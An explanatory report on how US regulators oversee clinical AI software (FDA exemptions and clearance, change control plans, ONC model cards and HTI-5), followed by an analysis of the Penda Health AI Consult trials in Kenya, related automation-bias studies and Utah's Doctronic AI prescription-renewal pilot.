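The table shows how the criteria apply to three kinds of tool. The first resembles eCART, the ward alert described earlier, and the other two follow the FDA's examples.

| | Alert for deterioration within 24 hours | Software that reads scans | Antibiotic adviser that shows its grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No image, signal or pattern | Met, if it uses only separate readings | Not met | Met |
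| 2. Medical information | Met | Not met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Not met, because it gives a specific and urgent prediction | Makes no difference | Met with a list of options |
| 4. Basis open to review | Doubtful when minutes count | Makes no difference | Met, if the grounds are sufficient |
| Result | Device | Device | Exempt |

The alert fails because of its purpose. Its inputs are mostly ordinary entries in the patient's record, but a nurse who has to respond within minutes cannot check 97 of them to see whether the score makes sense. The same reasoning would apply to an alert that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead. eCART has FDA clearance.

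The scan reader fails the first criterion and is therefore a device, as is software that only enhances an image or measures a nodule. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that takes the findings a radiologist has written after reading a scan and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If the software also analyzes the image to generate the findings, full oversight applies.

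Software that recommends antibiotics based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics is exempt from FDA oversight if it offers several drugs and explains its reasons. If it names one drug, the FDA will refrain from enforcing its device requirements only if no other drug is clinically appropriate. If the software also used spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would actively oversee it as a device.

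Whether a tool needs FDA review depends only loosely on its risk. Software that recommends antibiotics for sepsis can go on sale without review, even though a wrong choice can kill the patient, while software that measures nodules needs review even though a slight error may do no harm. The legal distinction is based on whether a doctor can check the output. A doctor can check a drug recommendation against the patient's notes but cannot check by eye what software has extracted from a signal. This reasoning is sound for software that applies a short list of rules, but it is less convincing for a machine-learning model that weighs hundreds of facts, because a list of the facts does not show the doctor whether the model weighed them well.

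### What clearance demands

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

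A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification instead, and can then serve as a predicate for later products. The FDA requires premarket approval for the highest-risk devices, which means the maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

A 510(k) application generally does not need a trial in patients. The maker of software that reads scans typically runs it on stored images that experts have labelled, then reports its sensitivity and specificity. Sometimes the maker also has doctors read the same images with and without the software. If the device connects to a network, the application must also cover cybersecurity.

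Such tests can show that a model detects what it is supposed to detect, but not that patients live longer or that the model will perform equally well at a hospital with different scanners and patients. The comparison with a predicate adds little evidence on either point, since the predicate may itself have reached the market after tests on stored cases. Clearance is still useful because the maker has to commit to a defined use, give the FDA test results for that use and market the tool only for that use. The maker of an exempt tool does not have to do any of this for the agency.

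### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits machine learning poorly. Retraining on recent data is an obvious remedy for drift, but if each retraining may require a new application, a company has a reason not to update an ageing model.

Since the end of 2022, the law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can release the updates in the plan without applying again. In guidance for AI software finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for the plan to have three parts.

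- **A description of the changes.** The maker lists each planned modification in enough detail for somebody to test it, and states whether every site will get the same update or each will get its own.
- **A protocol.** This sets out which data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version has to pass, and how users will receive the update and learn about it. The maker fixes the pass marks beforehand.
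- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

A hypothetical ward alert is cleared for adults, and its plan allows the maker to retrain the model once a year on newer admissions, with the same inputs. The maker can release the new version under the plan if it catches at least as many deteriorations as the old one, with no drop in PPV, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. If it fails that test, the maker may not release it. A version for children would need a new clearance however well it performed, because the plan covers only adults and a normal pulse for a four-year-old would be alarming in an older adult.

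The plan binds only the maker. The FDA regulates what companies sell and what they claim for it, but largely leaves medical practice to doctors, so Yale New Haven can plan to use eCART beyond its clearance. An authorised update can also make a hospital's chosen alert threshold unsuitable, as retraining can with the Epic Sepsis Model. The maker would not detect this in testing unless it checked the thresholds its customers use.

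### Model cards in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another agency within the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the large vendors seek certification.

Since January 2025, a developer whose certified software includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes, which together form what many people call a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers must also manage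 the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes lighter requirements for simpler decision aids that apply published evidence, including a citation and the developer's name.

These rules apply whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device, so they cover some software that the Cures Act exempts from FDA review. They set no minimum accuracy, so a model with an AUROC of 0.63 could comply if its developer reported that figure on the card. But a hospital could use a proper card to see how the developer tested the tool and on which patients, and then judge whether the result was likely to hold for its own patients.

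ONC's model card and risk management requirements will soon end. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping all the model card requirements from a criterion it would keep. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven more, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model card requirements. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of predictive tools, or regularly review that work, as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

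HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. Until then, the old requirements formally remain in force. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's review will then be the rule against discrimination in health care. That rule is no substitute for a test of accuracy, since a model could perform badly for every group of patients without discriminating against any of them.

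### After release

The FDA relies mainly on reports to learn about problems with devices in use. A manufacturer must normally tell the agency within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same rule applies to a malfunction that could cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors.

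Adverse event reporting suits obvious failures, such as a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire. A prediction model mostly fails by not flagging a patient who then gets worse. Someone has to suspect the software before filing a report, and a death may not raise suspicion because sepsis patients sometimes die even with good care. No single death would have revealed how many cases the Epic model was missing at Michigan. The duty to report doesn't apply to exempt software.

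*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The researchers suspect that the 510(k) route, which does not require such trials, lets through faults that testing in patients would have exposed.

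The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Many AI devices were new when the study ended, and a device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall. Most AI devices, recalled or not, have not been tested in a trial, so the share of untested devices among those recalled means little without the share among the rest. Listed companies sold just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products are more widely used and more people can notice a fault. The FDA's list includes whole scanners with AI inside, and the term "recall" covers software corrections as well as withdrawals from the market, so a recall does not necessarily mean that the model was wrong.

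A low recall rate would be just as hard to interpret, because the 890 devices without a recall include some that work well and some that nobody has checked since they went on sale.

### Lighter review and who does the checking

ONC said it dropped model cards because clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lower barriers to certification will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record vendors,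 welcomed many of the changes.

Part of this case is strong. Paperwork that nobody reads doesn't protect patients, and patients also die when a rule delays a good sepsis model. The FDA's old policy on single recommendations shows that a safety rule can make software worse, since a second option that no guideline supports doesn't help a doctor.

There is less evidence on the cards. ONC proposed to abolish them less than a year after they became compulsory, which left little time to show that they were useful. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show what the cards cost. That figure is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, spread across all developers of certified software.

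Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed removing the model card requirement. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because a doctor on a night shift has no time for a model card but the committee that decides whether to buy the model does. The committee can also use the card later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. Data on how often clinicians open the cards do not show whether they are useful to these committees. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

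Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist. A small rural hospital that depends on one vendor for its entire records system has much less leverage and is less likely to employ anyone who can evaluate the answers. The removal of the cards leaves hospitals with more to find out for themselves and no additional means of doing so. As noted earlier, few US hospitals do much to evaluate models on their own data. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that health organisations have asked the government for help with evaluating AI tools.

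Outside checks can reveal problems with AI software, as in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments before patients receive them. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, which means that clinicians approved more than half of the requests the software had not.

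Not all of those reversals are software errors, because a cautious system may pass every doubtful case to a person. The vendors also earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests, an incentive that makers of ward alerts do not have. But Medicare could count the reversals only because it required human review and kept the results. A hospital can similarly track a clinical model's results by recording each alert, the staff's response and every patient's outcome, including the outcomes of patients who had no alert.

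## A language model advising clinicians in Kenya: the Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Since 2024 it has recorded a large language model's advice during visits and what the clinician did next. Two studies in 2025 also included calls to patients a week or two after their visits to ask how they were. Researchers have used this information to assess the model's advice, the clinicians' response to it and the effect on patients.

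Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is part of the electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens during a visit.

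1. The clinician fills in a field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another.
2. The record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. Penda's standing instructions go with it. They summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of entries that deserve each level of alert.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
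4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model checks the entry again.

The clinician makes every decision and can leave a red alert unresolved. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not mention anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia.

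An earlier version, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Checking each field as the clinician leaves it solved that problem but made alert fatigue a greater risk. Penda controls the number of alerts by rewording the model's instructions, since there is no numerical threshold to adjust. It made the early wording more lenient because gaps in the patient's history were triggering too many red alerts.

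### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The results below are for the main period, which began in March.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
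|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it.

When two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. Since they did not know which visits involved AI Consult, random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who asked about allergies but did not write down the answer would look careless to the panel, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping.

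When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may give better ratings to notes that another language model has already checked. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis.

The 13% reduction in treatment errors is the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. Before the campaign, the reduction was only 4%, which could easily have been chance. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the model ran but nobody saw its alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell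 to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for this follow-up. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they came for.

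### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. By mid-July 2025 they had enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

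The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event. Neither group knew which patients had seen officers who used the tool.

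| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. The adjusted result therefore favoured the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

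### How the two results can disagree

The adjustment accounts for which clinic and which officer treated each patient. This matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the clinic in Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where the tool's users saw most of the patients, the raw comparison will show a higher failure rate for those users even if the tool made no difference.

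| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 fail (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 fail (1.3%) |
| Both together | 34 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 fail (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Differences between officers can have the same effect, since one busy officer with many failures can raise a whole group's raw failure rate.

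The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model, and the trial recorded only about two failures per officer. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What "no significant difference" means

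The confidence interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The result makes a large benefit or a large increase in failures unlikely. It doesn't show that AI Consult has no effect, because a modest benefit or a slight harm would also fit the data.

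The evidence on the most serious harms is much weaker. For death or hospital admission, the interval runs from 70% lower odds to 94% higher odds. The reviewers attributed no serious events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was an optimistic target for software that gives advice. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool:

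n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The totals below cover both groups. As in the trial, they include 50% more patients because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and a further margin for losing 10% of patients before the end.

| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Relative reduction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | about 7,700 |
| 1.5% | 25% | about 36,000 |
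| 1.75% | 12.5% | about 154,000 |

The trial's own calculation was slightly more cautious and gave 9,000 for the first row. The last row is close to what we would expect from the 2025 study if failures fell in proportion to treatment errors. So even if AI Consult prevents one treatment error in eight and patients benefit accordingly, a trial of this size would probably not detect the benefit. A separate analysis found that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

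### Better notes and unchanged prescriptions

A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a change in process, such as the quality of treatment plans, because flawed plans are much more common than failed treatments. In the trial, physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult. The results for diagnosis and completeness were similar.

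Specific treatment decisions did not clearly improve. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for officers without it, and correct use of antibiotics was no more common with the tool. The tool also did not increase the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run, though the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

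Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better care might not show up in outcomes because many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up on their own. The results support this explanation, since the panel in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. Most of what reviewers count as an error does not make a patient visibly worse within two weeks. Such errors may still matter later, for example if a clinician misses high blood pressure, but a 14-day trial cannot detect that.

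The first study's campaign may also explain the difference, since the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Some officers in the comparison group may have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, in which clinicians came to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place. That would make the two groups more alike.

### What officers did with red alerts

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert during the trial.

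| Panel's view of the advice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was mostly or definitely safe in 92% of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision unjustified in 716 cases (72%).

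Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe, so few of these 716 decisions can have stopped bad advice, which is what supporters of human oversight usually expect the person to do. The main problem was sound advice that officers did not follow or followed only in part, which happened in at least 723 cases even if every alert they followed in full was sound. AI Consult cannot prescribe or order a test itself, so its good advice helps a patient only if the officer acts on it.

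The 72% may overstate the problem. An officer who followed only part of the advice may have followed the part that mattered, and may have skipped the rest because the patient could not afford a test or the pharmacy had run out of a drug. Clinicians in the first study complained that they got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting up all medicine. The review also covered only red alerts, so it left out the errors that AI Consult missed. In the first study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the tool's final treatment rating was green.

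Ignoring an alert can be as dangerous as following a bad one. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups were unreliable at the time and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

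Clinicians also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit of 1,469 records from the 2024 version of the tool, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all cases, but they were evidently not filtering out the harmful advice, although some of it may have matched what they had already written. In 118 cases, the tool's advice led clinicians to completely remove a risk from their original notes. Penda's own check of 100 cases from the same version had found no harmful advice. With a true rate near 8%, chance alone would almost never produce that result, so Penda's reviewers probably applied a more lenient standard.

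### A second opinion from the doctor in the next room

The Penda reviewers judged written records, which omit anything the clinician failed to notice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, a community health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

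After seeing the LLM's comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the LLM had helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that rate by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive. They usefully dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also dropped one that would have been positive.

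Academic doctors reviewed the records of 59 patients without meeting them. The researchers had selected these patients because the on-site physician saw serious problems or large changes. The academics judged that the LLM's comments had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, but the physicians who had met the patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could again be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics valued the extra treatment that the LLM had prompted, but the physicians may have thought it would not help with the problem that had brought the patient in.

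Either group could be wrong, and a specialist may see a long-term risk that a busy physician discounts. But the two Penda studies relied on reviews of written records for their best results, and the Nigerian study shows how much more favourable such a review can be than the opinion of someone who has seen the patient.

Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the health workers chose among the LLM's suggestions. The health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, which is barely better than choosing at random. They knew that the LLM could be wrong, and the researchers had trained them to adopt only advice they agreed with. The advice was also part of the problem, as only 53% of the suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's.

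### Whether doctors catch the errors

Fully trained doctors also accept a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers did not tell them that some would receive sound suggestions and others suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports an average diagnostic score of 84.9% with sound advice and about 14 percentage points less with flawed advice. The course evidently did not protect the physicians from being misled, though real errors may be rarer or easier to spot than the inserted ones.

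Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the LLM's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

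| | A source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| LLM wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The table suggests that doctors use citations as a shortcut, but it does not prove that citations caused the difference, because the second row covers only 48 decisions and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. The LLM was right more often when its sources supported it, so the shortcut usually works, but it fails when a real source appears to back a wrong answer.

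Doctors also catch some kinds of error more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department where an LLM drafted 58 documents. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no basis in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly. No error in the final medical records was seriously consequential. The 2024 audit at Penda found fabricated content in 3.4% of cases, most often involving acronyms or drug names. A clinic that relies on clinicians to check an LLM's output would benefit from testing separately for errors in abbreviations and drug names.

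A doctor working with an LLM may do worse than the LLM alone if the doctor rejects some of its good advice and accepts some of its bad advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI again did no better than the AI alone. These comparisons favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. In Kano, the LLM's advice on laboratory tests improved when it received the physician's observations instead of the health worker's.

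### Evidence about a superseded model

The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolment ended in July 2025. The journal received the paper that December and accepted it in June 2026, by which time newer models had superseded GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to reason better.

A better model would not necessarily improve results for patients. The panel considered 92% of the advice in red alerts mostly or definitely safe, which left little room to improve its safety, but officers followed only 20% of it in full. A newer model might help by missing fewer errors, raising fewer needless alerts or giving advice that suits the clinic better, and officers might then follow more of it. The trial cannot show whether this would happen, but its results suggest that Penda should measure both a new model's accuracy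 and how officers respond to it.

The trial's reassuring findings also apply only to the version it tested. Penda built AI Consult so that the model could be replaced easily. But a new model may respond differently to the same instructions and give a red alert where the old one gave a yellow, much as retraining can change what an Epic sepsis score means. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda is presumably responsible for checking any replacement.

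Penda can test each update without another full-scale trial. It can run the new model silently, as it ran the tool for the comparison group in 2025, and have physicians review the visits where the new and old models disagree. It can then release the update to a random half of its clinical officers and compare the two halves on how often they act on alerts and how their patients fare. Pooling the results of several updates would bring Penda closer to the number of patients needed to detect a modest benefit, though only for the tool in general and not for any one model.

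## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah: the Doctronic pilot

Utah plans to let an AI system decide whether to renew prescriptions, whereas Penda's AI Consult only advises the clinician who decides. The state announced in January 2026 that a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York company with its own telehealth doctors, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions whose refills had run out. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first of its kind approved by a US state. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the checks become lighter in stages.

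### What Utah waived

Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs in Utah, and software cannot hold a licence. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that waive specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Doctronic's terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

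During the 12-month agreement, the state's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, when its AI authorises a renewal. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. Both protections apply only while Doctronic complies with the agreement, and neither covers its other services.

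Utah did not certify that the system is safe, and it cannot waive federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. The federal exemption for decision support seems unlikely to apply, since it covers software that advises a health professional.

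### The safeguards in the agreement

The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The 192 drugs on the original list include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Some listed drugs are still dangerous for the wrong patient, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

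Doctors withdraw from the process in three phases. The last column gives the highest rate of seriously wrong renewals that would still be plausible (at 95% confidence) if doctors reviewed one renewal per patient and found no serious errors.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
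| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Even if the first phase found no serious errors, the true rate could therefore be as high as one in 83 renewals. Phase three is weak at finding rare errors. If Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was seriously wrong, ten patients a month would get a harmful renewal, and the doctors' sample would include, on average, at most one of them.

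The agreement lists what the company must measure before each transition between phases, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state later told the licensing board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in one phase before starting the next. That leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results. The FDA asks makers of AI devices to set their pass marks in advance when they want approval for future updates, and Utah could have done the same. In phase two, the agreement requires a review of every case, although the office's director can change this requirement in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

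The AI has to pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about, and provide a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. It may not learn of many such harms, because the agreement does not require it to tell the patient's own doctor about a renewal, and that doctor is well placed to notice a problem.

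Doctronic's security duties mostly concern data and code. The company must encrypt health information, log access, keep test systems separate from live ones and check its software for tampering. It may not sell patient data, even with the names removed. The listed cybersecurity measures do not include testing how the chatbot responds to a user who tries to mislead it.

An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company has to protect the state agencies from claims over the pilot. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written four months after the launch. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice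 insurance for the AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, notes that courts have not yet decided who is liable in such cases.

Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaches its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can enforce its usual rules. No particular event, such as a death or a certain error rate, stops the pilot automatically.

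### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left.

1. She asks for a renewal on Doctronic's website. The site tells her that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She has to acknowledge this before going on.
2. She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside service.
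3. She uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her identity. If it cannot match them, it gives her an email address for technical support and the request ends.
4. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
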